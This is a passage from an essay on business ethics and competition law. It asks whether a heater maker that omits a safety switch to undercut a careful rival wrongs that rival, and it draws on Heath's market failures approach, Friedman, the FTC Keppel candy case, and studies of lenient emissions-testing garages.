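Whether the switch was worth fitting depends on how many fires it would prevent and how much damage they would do. Suppose that a fire in a Birch heater does 300,000 of damage, all of it to the neighbours' flats, and that Birch doesn't have to pay for it. The table gives the gains and losses on the 10,000 sales that Birch took from Alder, for two estimates of how much the missing switch adds to the chance that a heater will start a fire.

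| | Added chance of 3 in 100,000 | Added chance of 1 in 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | −100,000 | −100,000 |
| Birch | +110,000 | +110,000 |
| Buyers | +50,000 | +50,000 |
| Neighbours | −90,000 | −20,000 |
| Total | −30,000 | +40,000 |

The neighbours' figures are expected costs, meaning the damage multiplied by the chance of it. A chance of 3 in 100,000 comes to 9 a heater, and a chance of 1 in 150,000 comes to 2. Since the switch costs 6, it is worth fitting if it removes a chance of more than 1 in 50,000. (Expected costs are averages. Even on the higher estimate, 10,000 heaters would cause only 0.3 extra fires, so the likeliest number is none.)

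Alder loses 100,000 in both columns, so we can't tell from the size of its loss whether Birch wronged it. A larger loss wouldn't strengthen its case either. If Alder had charged 60 a heater instead of 50, it would have lost 200,000, but the buyers would have saved 150,000, so the totals would be the same.

Economists would call Alder's loss a transfer, because the 100,000 went to other people. Half went to the buyers, who pay 5 less for each heater, and half to Birch. The other 60,000 of Birch's 110,000 is what it saved on switches. But when a flat burns down, nobody gains what the family loses. In the passage that Cornell quotes, Posner contrasts his petrol station with one that destroys its rival's pumps.

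The danger to the neighbours is an *external cost*, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in the price. On the higher estimate, the neighbours bear 9 for every heater sold, and neither Birch nor the buyer pays any of it. If Birch had to compensate them for each fire, it could save 9 by spending 6 on the switch, and would probably fit it without being asked.

### What markets are for

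McMahon argued in *Morality and the Invisible Hand* (1981) that markets have an "implicit morality". Moriarty explains in *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach* (2019) that McMahon started from an economic theorem that perfectly competitive markets reach *Pareto efficient* results, in which nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. Perfect competition requires, among other things, that no company has power over prices, that everyone knows what they are buying, and that there are no external costs. McMahon concluded from these conditions that companies should not fix prices or deceive their customers, and that they should correct buyers' mistaken beliefs about a product.

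Heath developed a similar theory, the *market failures approach*, most fully in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). A market failure occurs when a market produces an inefficient result because one of the conditions doesn't hold. Companies may compete by making cheaper, better or new products, but they may not profit from market failures, even if the law lets them. Birch's heater is cheaper, but partly because the neighbours now bear a risk that Birch could have paid to remove.

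In an earlier article, *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, Heath explains that competition needs a justification because it is usually bad for the competitors. Two sellers would both earn more if neither cut its price, but antitrust law forbids them to agree on this. Similarly, if all athletes train twice as hard, the most talented one still wins, and they all have less free time. Society encourages competition because other people benefit from lower prices or better sport. Steroid use, like extra training, forces rivals to keep up, but it damages athletes' health. Heath therefore judges a method of winning by its effects and not by the competitors' motives, since they all want to win.

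The rules of a competition can't list every harmful method. Heath uses the term "gaming" for the use of methods that the rules would forbid if someone had thought of them, or if a ban were practical. For example, some asthma drugs improve breathing during a race. Officials don't ban them because they can't easily tell which athletes have asthma, but a healthy athlete who takes them still acts against the purpose of the doping rules. Safety law has gaps for the same reasons. Legislators may never have thought about portable heaters, or inspecting every heater might cost more than the fires do.

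The purpose of a market doesn't obviously create duties for the companies in it. Long points out that Rawls thought markets should make everyone better off, and the worst-off as well off as possible, but left that aim to society's institutions and let individuals make economic decisions in their own interest. Heath has a reasonable answer, because his theory doesn't require Birch to promote efficiency. He thinks ordinary morality applies to business, and that competition exempts companies from particular parts of it when other people benefit. One such exemption lets Birch take Alder's customers. Birch would need a different one to endanger the family upstairs, and it is hard to see what would justify that.

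One can criticise Birch without any theory of markets. Most people think it wrong to expose the neighbours to a risk of fire to save a little money, and McMahon himself allows ordinary principles such as "do no harm" to override efficiency. The theory matters more to Alder than to the family because, like Cornell's, it limits when a company may take a rival's trade. Heath thinks the benefits of the competition as a whole outweigh the wrongness of the harm competitors do each other. If a particular way of competing does more damage than good, nothing seems to outweigh the harm to Alder.

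Heath doesn't draw this conclusion, and Birch could reply by pointing to the words "as a whole". Letting companies design their own products may be a good practice even if some of the designs are bad. But an athlete on steroids could likewise reply that sport as a whole is good for the public.

According to a review of *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Heath doesn't base his rules on rights or fairness. So a company can break one of them without wronging anyone in particular. To show that Birch's fault wronged it, Alder still needs something like Cornell's claim that unjustified conduct wrongs whoever loses by it.

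### Keeping the law and dealing honestly

Friedman argued in a 1970 essay that managers work for a company's owners and should generally make as much money for them as they can. He thought they must do so within the law and ethical custom, competing openly and without deception or fraud. But in his view, a manager who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's own interests require is in effect taxing other people and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which only elected governments should do. He accepted external costs, which he called "neighborhood effects", as one reason for governments to act.

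On this view, Birch has done nothing wrong as long as its packaging doesn't mislead buyers. Friedman would have had no objection to Alder's directors fitting the switch to attract buyers, but if they did it for the neighbours' sake, he would have objected that they were spending the owners' money to benefit other people.

There are good reasons to leave the matter to legislators. They can hear from the neighbours and from tenants who can barely afford a heater, and they can bind every company at once, so that the careful ones don't lose sales. But honest dealing, like Mill's warning labels, doesn't protect the family upstairs, so until the legislature acts, Friedman's limits give them little protection unless ethical custom happens to cover heaters.

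In *No Need for Morality*, Gauthier (1982) went further than Friedman, arguing that morality is unnecessary in perfectly competitive markets because people who pursue their own interests there already serve everyone's. Heath replies that no real market is perfectly competitive, and he thinks Friedman also confused permission to compete with freedom from moral restraint. Heath's criticism seems fair to Gauthier but a little unfair to Friedman, who wanted governments to deal with pollution because he knew that markets were imperfect.

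Heath's most vivid example doesn't settle his disagreement with Friedman either. After Hungary privatised its food production, some manufacturers improved the colour of their paprika by grinding old paint into it, much of it lead-based. Others had to copy them to stay competitive. After an epidemic of lead poisoning in 1994, officials had all the paprika in the country taken off the shelves and destroyed. The case shows how one company's bad practice can spread, but Friedman would have condemned this practice too, because selling paint as spice is deception. He and Heath disagree about a company that is honest with its customers but harms somebody else.

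### Trouble with efficiency

Critics of Heath have mostly attacked his reliance on efficiency. A change is a *Pareto improvement* if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. Birch's arrival fails this test in both columns of the table because Alder loses. It would still fail if Birch had fitted the switch and saved money with a cheaper factory instead. Moriarty shows that McMahon and Heath in practice rely on something closer to *Kaldor–Hicks efficiency*, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. On the lower estimate of the risk, Birch and the buyers gain 160,000 while Alder and the neighbours lose 120,000, so the change passes this test. On the higher estimate, the change fails because the losses are 190,000.

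But the winners don't have to compensate anyone. On the lower estimate, the neighbours bear an expected cost of 20,000 so that other people can have cheaper heaters and higher profits. If cheap heaters sell mostly in crowded blocks, many of those neighbours will be poor. Abraham Singer's *Justice Failure* (2018) questions the idea that companies can concentrate on efficiency and leave equality to the welfare state. Someone who shares his doubts may think that Birch could have treated the neighbours improperly even if the total is positive.

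Another objection comes from the theory of the second best. Once a market has one imperfection, removing others doesn't necessarily make it more efficient. In Moriarty's example, a government already subsidises coal, oil and gas, and it might do more good by subsidising solar power as well than by ending one of the existing subsidies. Similarly, perhaps some tenants can't afford a heater at 50 and keep warm with paraffin stoves, which start more fires than Birch's heaters do. Birch's heaters then make a block safer when they replace stoves, but more dangerous when they replace Alder's heaters.

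McMahon concluded that his rules were only indirectly relevant to most actual business, and Steinberg (2017) makes a similar criticism of Heath's rules in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*. Heath keeps his rules as rules of thumb that must be checked against the facts of each market. Moriarty replies that nobody has shown that they lead to better results than other rules would. This is a serious problem for a general code of business ethics, but it matters less for a single product. Someone who knew how many fires the switch would prevent, and what people would use instead of Birch's heater, could work out the answer without relying on rules of thumb.

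Companies rarely know that much, however. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, discuss a factory that dumps waste in a river, upstream of its own customers. The efficient amount of waste may be more than zero, because the customers may prefer some pollution and lower prices. To find that amount, the factory would have to know how much pollution they would accept, and at what price. Under one of Heath's rules, companies should minimise external costs. Taken literally, this would require Birch to fit the switch even on the lower estimate, spending 6 to prevent damage worth 2. If the rule means only that external costs should be at the efficient level, Birch likewise has to know which estimate is right.

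Endörfer and Larue also object that a mere transfer can do terrible harm. They imagine Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings. Blue apples come into fashion, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann starves while her competitor prospers. The market has worked efficiently, yet they think that severe harm to someone in Ann's position is a strong reason against the transactions that cause it. If they are right, there may also be a reason against Birch's ruining a competitor. But that reason would apply equally if Birch had ruined it with a cheaper factory, so it can't support a complaint about the switch.

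They propose a less demanding rule, under which companies may make any mutually beneficial trade as long as they don't discriminate against people, for instance on grounds of race or sex, and don't exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. A fire in somebody's home is plainly a significant harm. Whether it is foreseeable depends on how many of Birch's sales one counts. The 10,000 heaters in the example will probably cause no extra fires, but on the higher estimate 100,000 would cause about three, which a company that plans to stay in business can foresee.

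### Who bears the risk and who has judged it

So far only the neighbours have been at risk. Suppose instead that Birch's buyers all live in detached houses and any fire damages only their own property. The boxes say that the heater has no switch and that this adds a 3 in 100,000 chance of a serious fire. The expected damage is still 90,000 and the total is still −30,000, but the people who bear the risk have agreed to it. Friedman would see nothing wrong, and Heath probably wouldn't either, because there is no external cost and nobody lacks information. A buyer who never leaves the heater on when she goes out may reasonably think her own risk is below average. On Cornell's account, Alder has no complaint, because it has lost to a product that people knowingly preferred.

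The buyers can consent only for themselves. If they live in flats, they are also choosing a risk for their neighbours, and may share the blame. Heath's later book *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023) would support this because, as Mejia and Mass explain, it extends his approach from managers to everyone who takes part in a capitalist economy.

Now suppose that the risk falls on the buyers, but the boxes don't say that the switch is missing and most people assume every heater has one. Birch has told no lies, so Friedman's verdict depends on whether keeping quiet about a known misunderstanding counts as deception, which is arguable either way. For McMahon and Heath, Birch clearly acts wrongly, because it profits from its customers' ignorance. Moriarty notes that their rule can be demanding, since a fund manager would have to tell buyers everything she knew about a company's finances before selling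 its shares. But Birch could comply by printing one line on the box. If it doesn't, and it gains sales only because buyers think they are getting a switch, Alder has a much better case than it would have against an honest rival.

In the example of the flats, equally competent engineers might disagree about the risk, with half accepting the higher estimate and half the lower. If Birch gives the two estimates equal weight, the expected damage is 55,000, which is 5,000 less than it saves by leaving out the switch. If it gives the higher estimate a weight of 60%, the expected damage rises to 62,000, which is 2,000 more than the saving. Nobody could sensibly blame a company for a choice that depends on such a small difference in weighting. Friedman would treat the disagreement as another reason to leave the decision to legislators. A follower of Heath could say that Birch acted reasonably on what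 it knew, provided it had tried to find out more. The disagreement is a poor excuse if Birch preferred not to know the answer and so skipped a test costing 5,000 that would have settled the question.

Alder's standard may also be excessive. If the lower estimate is correct, Alder is spending 6 a heater to prevent damage worth 2, and Birch is right on grounds of efficiency not to copy it. Heath and Friedman would agree that Alder has simply lost to a cheaper product. But Birch's heater may still not be safe enough. If a simpler cut-out costs 1 a heater and prevents three-quarters of the fires, which is worth 1.5, then on Heath's approach Birch should have fitted it. Someone who cares more about harm to neighbours than about total costs and benefits might ask for more. But almost everything people do imposes some small risk on others, and a company that had to remove every risk couldn't sell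 heaters at all.

A regulator might have considered the switch and decided against requiring it. For Friedman, that decision settles whether Birch may leave the switch out. On Heath's approach, the regulator's reasons also matter. If it concluded that the fires prevented would not be worth 6 a heater, Birch has good evidence that it may leave the switch out. If it thought the switch was worth having but couldn't afford inspectors, its decision is no evidence about the danger. And if it relied on Birch's old test results while Birch was withholding worse ones, Birch can't use the decision to justify leaving the switch out. Friedman would presumably agree about the last case, since Birch misled the regulator.

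If the regulator has never thought about heaters, Heath's idea of gaming applies only if Birch defeats the purpose of an existing rule. Birch would be gaming if, for example, the law required a switch in wall-mounted heaters and Birch put its heater on wheels to avoid the requirement. If no law deals with heaters, the case against Birch rests on the danger itself. Friedman would still look to the legislature, but he also wanted companies to respect ethical custom. If all five heater makers have fitted switches for years because they think neighbours deserve the protection, Birch may be breaking such a custom.

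### Imports made to lower standards

Manufacturers often make a complaint like Alder's about imports. When a factory that pays for pollution controls and decent wages loses orders to a foreign one that doesn't have to, its owners call the competition unfair. In *Fairness in trade I*, Risse (2007) asks whether such industries can legitimately insist that their government help them compete. The claim that they can is called the Pauper-Labor Argument, and Risse says many economists dismiss it when teaching undergraduates.

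Low wages and pollution both make goods cheaper, but they raise different problems. Heath argues in *Ideal theory in an nth-best world* (2013) that the same principle sets wages in poor and rich countries, so it is difficult to criticise what "pauper labour" earns without criticising capitalism as a whole. A company that pays the going rate at home can't easily object when its rival pays the going rate abroad. Pollution is more like the missing switch, because it harms people who neither work for the factory nor buy from it. Dangerous working conditions are harder to classify. Workers who know the dangers and could take other jobs are rather like the informed buyers of Birch's heaters, but many workers have no such choice.

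Low standards can also be a reasonable policy. A poor country may decide that it needs factories more than clean air, just as a regulator may decide that tenants need cheap heaters more than safety switches. Such a decision deserves more respect if the people who breathe the smoke had a say in it. Risse also asks whether people oppressed in one country have a fairness complaint against another country that trades with theirs. If they do, a foreign manufacturer can't simply adopt their complaint as its own.

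In Risse's later book with Gabriel Wollner, *On Trade Justice* (2019), the central requirement of fair trade is that neither states nor companies should exploit others. The book defines exploitation in trade as a "power-induced failure of reciprocity", which leads to an unfair division of benefits and burdens. On this account, a factory that uses its power to keep wages down may be exploiting its workers. It has no such power over a competitor on another continent, so the competitor would need a different ground for complaint.

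Critics have also questioned whether the account fits companies as well as it fits states. *Exploitation, Trade Justice, and Corporate Obligations* (2022) finds it unclear how the account's requirements on companies relate to its requirements on states. In another discussion of the book, Suttle asks whether one conception of fairness can suit such different agents and institutions. This matters here because much of the argument over trade standards concerns what governments may do about imports, whereas Alder's complaint is against another company.

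When governments respond to such complaints at all, they usually impose tariffs, and under Heath's own rules, companies should not lobby for tariffs. A manufacturer may be right about the smoke and still mainly want to keep out cheap goods. As with the resentment of Alder's owners, one can test this by asking whether the manufacturer would still complain if the foreign factory cleaned up its smoke.

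## How courts have treated lawful but unscrupulous competition

In the 1930s, some American candy makers refused to sell to children by a game of chance and were losing trade to competitors who did. It was unclear whether any criminal law forbade the game. The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Federal Trade Commission v. R. F. Keppel & Bro., Inc.* (1934), and it resembles Alder's position more closely than the disputes over tea ships, war news or toner cartridges do.

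### Break and take

R. F. Keppel & Bro. made boxes of candy for shops to sell by the piece, often near schools. One box held 120 pieces at 1 cent each, and four of the wrappers had a cent hidden inside. Another held 60 pieces, and a child learned the price of a piece only after unwrapping it. Ten cost 1 cent, ten cost 2 cents and forty cost 3 cents. In a third box of 200, a few pieces had coloured centres that won a prize, such as more candy or a set of pencils. The trade called these boxes "break and take". The candy in them was smaller or worse than the candy in ordinary boxes at a similar price.

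The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition, ordered Keppel to stop under Section 5 of the FTC Act of 1914, which bans "unfair methods of competition" without defining them. The FTC found that the boxes encouraged children to gamble and took a good deal of trade from makers of ordinary candy. Forty or more manufacturers sold them, and Keppel's sales alone were about $234,000 a year. Many others refused because they thought it a "reprehensible encouragement of gambling among children", and this put them at a disadvantage. Still others disliked the practice but had adopted it to avoid losing customers.

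Birch could make much the same defence as Keppel, which said that it deceived nobody, that it wasn't creating a monopoly, and that its competitors were free to sell candy in the same way. A court of appeals agreed with Keppel and set aside the FTC's order.

The Supreme Court restored the order, although it was willing to assume that there was no deception and that any competitor could copy Keppel. Justice Harlan Stone relied on an earlier case about cotton goods labeled "Natural Wool", in which the Court had held that a trader may not force rivals to choose between adopting a dishonest practice and losing their trade. Stone thought the same reasoning covered a practice that, "even though it is not criminal", rivals felt "a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt".

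This is a good reply to anyone who tells Alder that it could have left out the switch too. If Alder's directors think that would be wrong, being free to copy Birch doesn't solve their problem, because they must still choose between doing something they think is wrong and losing sales.

### Why the candy was unfair

Stone did not think putting rivals in this position was always unfair. He wrote that Section 5 does not authorise regulation whose only purpose is to relieve merchants of "troublesome competition" or to censor the morals of businesspeople. He also declined to say that the FTC could ban every unethical way of competing, whatever its character or consequences.

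Stone therefore needed more than the discomfort of the competitors who refused to sell this way, so he also relied on the effect on customers and on public opinion. The boxes exploited children, who could not protect themselves. The community condemned selling by chance, and the common law and criminal statutes had long treated it as contrary to public policy. Keppel argued that the laws against gambling and lotteries didn't cover its boxes in most states, or perhaps in any, and Stone left that question open. Selling the boxes may therefore have been illegal in some places, and where it was lawful, it was still similar to practices that were illegal.

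Alder can make some of the same arguments. The family upstairs can't protect itself from Birch's heater any better than a child could resist the candy boxes, and a fire is far worse than an undersized piece of candy. But the adults who buy the heater can read its packaging. There was also an old body of law against lotteries, and there is none against heaters without switches, so Birch could fairly say that it hasn't come close to breaking any rule.

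The trade's reaction also matters. Stone noted that "a large share of the industry" either held out against the boxes or reluctantly adopted a practice it considered unscrupulous, and he thought that denying such a method was unfair would pervert the ordinary meaning of the word. One company's scruples would have been much weaker evidence, because a company can have scruples about almost anything. If four of the five heater makers refuse to sell a heater without a switch, even as they lose customers to the fifth, their refusal is some evidence that the practice is unfair, but if only Alder refuses, a judge might reasonably wonder whether Alder is too cautious.

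Stone's reasoning also fits Alder better if Alder installed the switch out of conscience. A candy maker that stuck to ordinary boxes only because its machines couldn't hide a cent in a wrapper would lose the same trade as its principled competitors, but its problem would be its machinery, which a loan might fix. On Cornell's account, this maker would have as good a complaint as the others, since all of them lost trade to conduct that nobody could justify. On Stone's, the special burden falls on those who think they ought not to compete in that way. His opinion isn't a theory of who was wronged, and we shouldn't read too much into the phrase about moral compulsion. Still, it recognizes, as a tally of lost profits would not, that Keppel made it expensive for other people to do what they believed was right.

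The makers who gave in seem to have a much weaker complaint than those who held out. Keppel put pressure on them too, and they may have resented it, but by the time they complained they were selling the same boxes to the same children.

### A narrower reading

Fourteen years earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had read the same words much more narrowly. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Gratz* (1920), the defendants sold the steel ties and jute bagging used to bind and wrap cotton bales. They would sell six ties only to a buyer who also took six yards of bagging. The FTC ordered them to stop, and the Court upheld a decision to annul the order.

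Justice James McReynolds wrote that "unfair methods" clearly did not include practices never before considered either immoral, because of "deception, bad faith, fraud or oppression", or dangerous to competition. He found that the FTC had alleged nothing showing that the public had suffered or that competitors "had reasonable ground for complaint". He added that private merchants must keep reasonable discretion over their own methods if real competition is to continue.

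On this approach, a company with a new way of cutting costs gets the benefit of the doubt, and Birch would probably win. Stone took the opposite view of novelty. He pointed out that Congress had rejected the older phrase "unfair competition" as too narrow, and that the members who settled the final wording thought a list of forbidden practices would be out of date at once, because people would invent others. But the two decisions are closer than they look, because even Stone relied on the fact that people had condemned lotteries for generations. Neither opinion gives much support to a company that objects to something nobody has thought about before.

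A remark in Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *Gratz* limits what Alder can take from *Keppel*. He said an FTC proceeding is "strictly a preventive measure taken in the interest of the general public" and does not aim to compensate anyone for an injury, or even to protect particular people from future injury. The candy makers who had held out got rid of a method of competition they hated, but they recovered none of their losses and nobody had to apologise to them.

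### Section 5 today

The FTC has had trouble using Section 5 against conduct that breaks no other competition law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, recounts the history in *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026), which argues for narrower enforcement. In 1972, the Supreme Court held that the FTC need not rely on antitrust considerations alone. But between 1980 and 1984, appeals courts threw out three of its orders, which concerned makers of petrol additives, the pricing of lumber and a publisher of airline timetables. The courts' reasons included that the FTC had no clear test for telling proper conduct from improper, and that businesses could not tell how to comply. The point is fair, although the Chamber has an obvious interest in making it. According to Cornell, heater designers face the same difficulty.

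In 2015, the FTC issued a one-page statement that tied Section 5 closely to ordinary antitrust principles. It withdrew the statement in 2021 and replaced it in 2022 with a much broader policy, which Lina Khan, then its chair, said "reactivates Section 5" in the FTC's announcement. Under that policy, a method of competition is unfair if it goes beyond competing on the merits (for example, because it is coercive, exploitative or deceptive) and tends to damage competitive conditions. Selling children a gamble is a plausible example of exploitation. Alder could try to describe Birch's treatment of the neighbours in the same way, but it would also have to explain how a cheaper heater damages competitive conditions.

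The 2022 policy is still formally in force, but it is unclear how much it matters. Mondaq's *Old Debates Die Hard* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who became chair in 2025, has neither endorsed nor rejected it. Under him, the FTC has used Section 5 against noncompete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to work for a rival. It settled one such case in September 2025, and in April 2026 it found that the agreements used by the company Rollins were an unfair method of competition. Ferguson and a fellow commissioner, Mark Meador, explained that they weigh the harm such an agreement does to competition against any benefits that a less restrictive one could not achieve. Birch would pass that test, because leaving out a switch doesn't restrain anyone from competing. Keppel might have passed it too, since forty manufacturers were selling the same kind of box.

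Meador wants to go further. In a September 2026 speech, he called for "restoring Section 5's independent function", although he did not make clear which practices he would ban. Other developments may stop him. According to The Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and a bill now before Congress would end the agency's power over unfair methods. Ferguson is also moving cases from the FTC's own tribunal to the federal courts, where they would be decided from the start by judges, who objected to broad readings of Section 5 in the 1980s.

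None of this would allow Alder itself to sue. As the U.S. Chamber of Commerce explains, Congress left the ban on unfair methods of competition out of its definition of the "antitrust laws", so private companies can't use the ordinary antitrust remedies, including triple damages, to enforce it. Alder can ask the FTC to act, as any other company can.

### When competitors sue

Other laws do let competitors sue for themselves. Under the Lanham Act, an American federal statute, a company can sue a rival that misleads customers. POM Wonderful used it to sue Coca-Cola over the label on a pomegranate and blueberry juice blend. Coca-Cola argued that the label complied with federal rules on naming juice blends. In 2014, the Supreme Court held that compliance with those rules did not stop POM from suing. It didn't decide whether the label was misleading, and a jury later found for Coca-Cola.

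The ruling supports Alder on one point, that a company can obey the regulations written for its product and still be liable to a competitor for how it sold the product. But POM could rely on a statute about misleading customers. If Birch's boxes say "no cut-off switch" in large letters, Alder can't use that statute, and the law treats Birch's heater like any other cheap product.

Coca-Cola also accused POM of having *unclean hands*, an old defence that lets a court refuse to help someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. Coca-Cola could point out that the FTC had found some of POM's own health claims misleading. The defence makes little sense if a competitor sues purely on the public's behalf, because the competitor's own deception doesn't help shoppers who misread a juice label. It makes more sense if the suit is POM's own complaint, since we often tell people that they are in no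 position to complain about what they do themselves. The candy makers who gave in would have faced the same objection. The defence doesn't prove that the complaint is personal, though, because a court may simply not want to reward a wrongdoer, and courts can also consider the public's interest in stopping the deception.

Many suits by competitors depend on a law that the rival has broken. Diva Limousine, a Californian car service, accused Uber of undercutting it by wrongly treating drivers as independent contractors, which saved Uber the cost of complying with labour law. Germany has a general rule for such complaints in section 3a of its Act against Unfair Competition. A company competes unfairly if it breaks a legal rule that is partly meant to regulate the market in the interests of its participants, and the breach is likely to do appreciable harm to consumers, competitors or others in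 the market. If a regulation of that kind required a switch and Birch ignored it, Alder could sue to make Birch stop. In 1914, Senator Francis Newlands, who introduced the bill that became the FTC Act, told the Senate admiringly that Germany was willing to condemn business practices simply for being against good morals. Section 3a doesn't go that far, so it doesn't cover Birch, which has broken no rule.

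In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the Supreme Court of California considered a mobile phone company that sold handsets below cost to sign up subscribers to its network. Firms that sold only handsets could not compete. California bans "unfair" business practices, but the court held that judges may not use this ban to condemn a practice if the legislature has permitted it or has decided that nobody should be able to sue over it. The court distinguished permitting a practice from merely failing to prohibit it. A law that expressly allowed heaters without switches would therefore protect Birch, but the mere absence of a law against them would not. This distinction is close to the moral difference between a legislature that considered requiring the switch and decided not to, and one that never thought about heaters.

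The court then made this route almost unavailable to companies like Alder. It said that when one competitor sues another, a practice is unfair only if it threatens to breach antitrust law, violates the policy or spirit of that law, or otherwise significantly harms competition. The danger to the family upstairs isn't harm to competition, so a Californian court could accept that Birch had no permission to leave the switch out and still reject Alder's claim.

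### Victims or useful enforcers

Cornell takes suits like POM's as evidence that misconduct wrongs the competitors it harms, although he accepts that competitors' standing to sue may be "a matter of policy rather than morality". In *Rivalrous Remedies*, Shapira and Lavie (2026) explain in detail what that policy might be. They examine nine legal doctrines that deter misconduct by giving the wrongdoer's rival an advantage, and conclude that all of them arose because too few people were enforcing the law.

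False advertising is a clear example. A shopper who slightly overpaid for juice won't sue, but a competing drinks company loses real money and probably knows the product well enough to prove that the label is misleading. In an Oxford law blog post about their article, Lavie and Shapira say that competitors can bring such suits even when they are not the direct victims. On this view, the law relies on companies like POM to protect shoppers by challenging misleading labels.

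The explanation is most convincing where the competitor's reward does not depend on its losses. If a patent holder forces aggressive licences on its customers, American courts may respond by letting its competitors use the patent for free. A competitor can benefit from this even if it suffered no harm, so it would be strange to see the benefit as repair for a wrong. When a court awards a company the profits it lost, both explanations fit.

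Lavie and Shapira also think that competitors make rather poor enforcers. A lawsuit is expensive, and if it succeeds, every honest company in the trade benefits without having paid for it. Companies may also gain from a rival's misconduct. If one cigarette maker advertises that smoking is nearly harmless, the others have no reason to object. Competitors are therefore likely to sue regularly only in markets with very few companies, where the one that sues gets most of the benefit. These points help show whether Alder would make a good enforcer, but they have very little bearing on whether Birch wronged Alder, since that can't depend on how many other heater makers would share the cost of a lawyer.

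The law may rely on people to enforce a rule because they are useful, but they can still have a grievance. One of Shapira and Lavie's examples comes from family law. When one parent turns a child against the other, courts often give the rejected parent more time with the child instead of fining the parent at fault. This may well be an efficient way to deter such behaviour, but the rejected parent has still been wronged. The law can let people enforce a rule because they are useful, because they are victims, or because victims tend to be useful.

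*Keppel* is unusual because this policy can't explain what Stone said about the candy makers. They had no right to sue under Section 5, so he had no reason to consider whether they would make good enforcers. Yet he thought it mattered that Keppel had made them choose between losing trade and acting against their conscience. He may have mentioned this because Section 5 covers only methods of *competition*, which meant the FTC had to show some effect on competitors, or because their refusal to copy Keppel showed that decent people in the trade disapproved of the boxes. But he also described the burden on them as part of what made the method unfair, and the natural reading is that he thought Keppel was treating both them and the children unfairly. If he was right, *Keppel* gives Alder some support, provided that leaving out a switch is as clearly wrong as teaching schoolchildren to gamble.

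## Whether less careful rivals cause the losses complained of

A judge who was sure that Birch had competed unfairly would still have to ask how much of Alder's 100,000 the missing switch cost it, since some of Alder's customers might have left anyway. The question also matters outside court because, on Cornell's account, Birch wronged Alder only if Birch's unjustified conduct caused Alder a loss.

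### What Alder would have lost anyway

The natural method is to compare what happened with what would have happened if Birch had fitted the switch. Each heater would then have cost Birch 40 instead of 34. Suppose Birch would have charged 49 and still taken 2,000 of the 10,000 sales, from buyers who liked its design, had seen its advertisements or wanted to pay 1 less. Alder would have lost those 2,000 sales even to a careful rival, so the missing switch accounts for the other 8,000. At a profit of 10 per heater, that is a loss of 80,000.

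Alder has to leave out the 2,000 sales because Birch could justify taking them. People want companies to compete by designing and marketing their products well, and if Alder could claim for those sales, a company that had done one thing wrong would have to answer for everything it did well. Alder also can't compare its position with one in which Birch sold no heaters. That comparison would give the full 100,000, but Birch had no duty to stay out of the business.

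Many buyers have mixed motives. Someone may like both Birch's colours and its price, so asking her why she bought the heater won't settle whether she counts towards Alder's 8,000. She does only if she would have bought from Alder had Birch's heater come with a switch and cost 49.

Birch could dispute that it would have charged 49 for a heater with the switch. At that price it would have sold 2,000 heaters and earned 18,000. At 45, with the switch, it would have earned only 5 a heater, but 50,000 in all if it still sold 10,000. If Birch would have charged 45 anyway, Alder would have lost all 10,000 sales to a safe heater, so the missing switch caused none of Alder's loss.

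Alder can fairly reply that if both companies had a unit cost of 40, it could have matched any price Birch could afford, so Birch would have had good reason not to start a price war. With a unit cost of 34, Birch can afford prices at which Alder loses money on every heater. But this is only a guess about what Birch would have done. Better evidence would be the price of another Birch model that has a switch, or a pricing plan Birch drew up before it dropped the part.

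A third company makes the comparison harder. Suppose it also sells a heater without a switch for 45, and would have taken the same 8,000 buyers if Birch had fitted one. Birch can then say that fitting a switch would have made no difference to Alder, and the third company can say the same about itself. It would be strange if each company's carelessness excused the other's, so it seems better to ask what would have happened if both had fitted switches. Alder would then have kept the sales, so its complaint is against the two companies together, though this doesn't settle how they should share responsibility.

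### Customers who leave a strict garage

The best evidence that careful firms lose business comes from car emissions tests. New York State leaves the testing to private garages and fixes the price, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that ought to fail. This can win them the owner's future business, which can be worth more than $2,000 a year in servicing and repairs on a single car.

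*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the following year. Facilities with more competitors nearby were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

The 11% doesn't measure how much trade honest garages lost to dishonest ones. Some owners presumably got rid of the car, and others may have been annoyed by a result they deserved and gone to a garage that was just as strict. An honest garage with a complaint like Alder's would have to count only the customers who left because they expected another garage to cheat for them.

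The comparison with Alder is also imperfect because passing a car that should fail is illegal. In 2010, the state revoked the inspection licences of 66 facilities and suspended those of 109. The customers' motives also differ, because a driver with a car that should fail wants the lenient test itself, while most people who buy Birch's heater want the lower price and would probably take the switch if it were free.

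### Rivals and everyone's standards

Losing customers is different from lowering one's standards. Alder could lose 10,000 sales and still keep its switch, or it could drop the switch at once and lose no customers. Evidence about falling standards is therefore relevant to Alder's complaint that Birch put it under pressure, but not to its claim for lost profit.

The New York tests also provide some evidence of this kind. Bennett and colleagues found that each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the car's age, mileage and model and for the neighbourhood. Since about 7% of cars failed, that is roughly one failing car in a hundred. They estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure without competitors that close.

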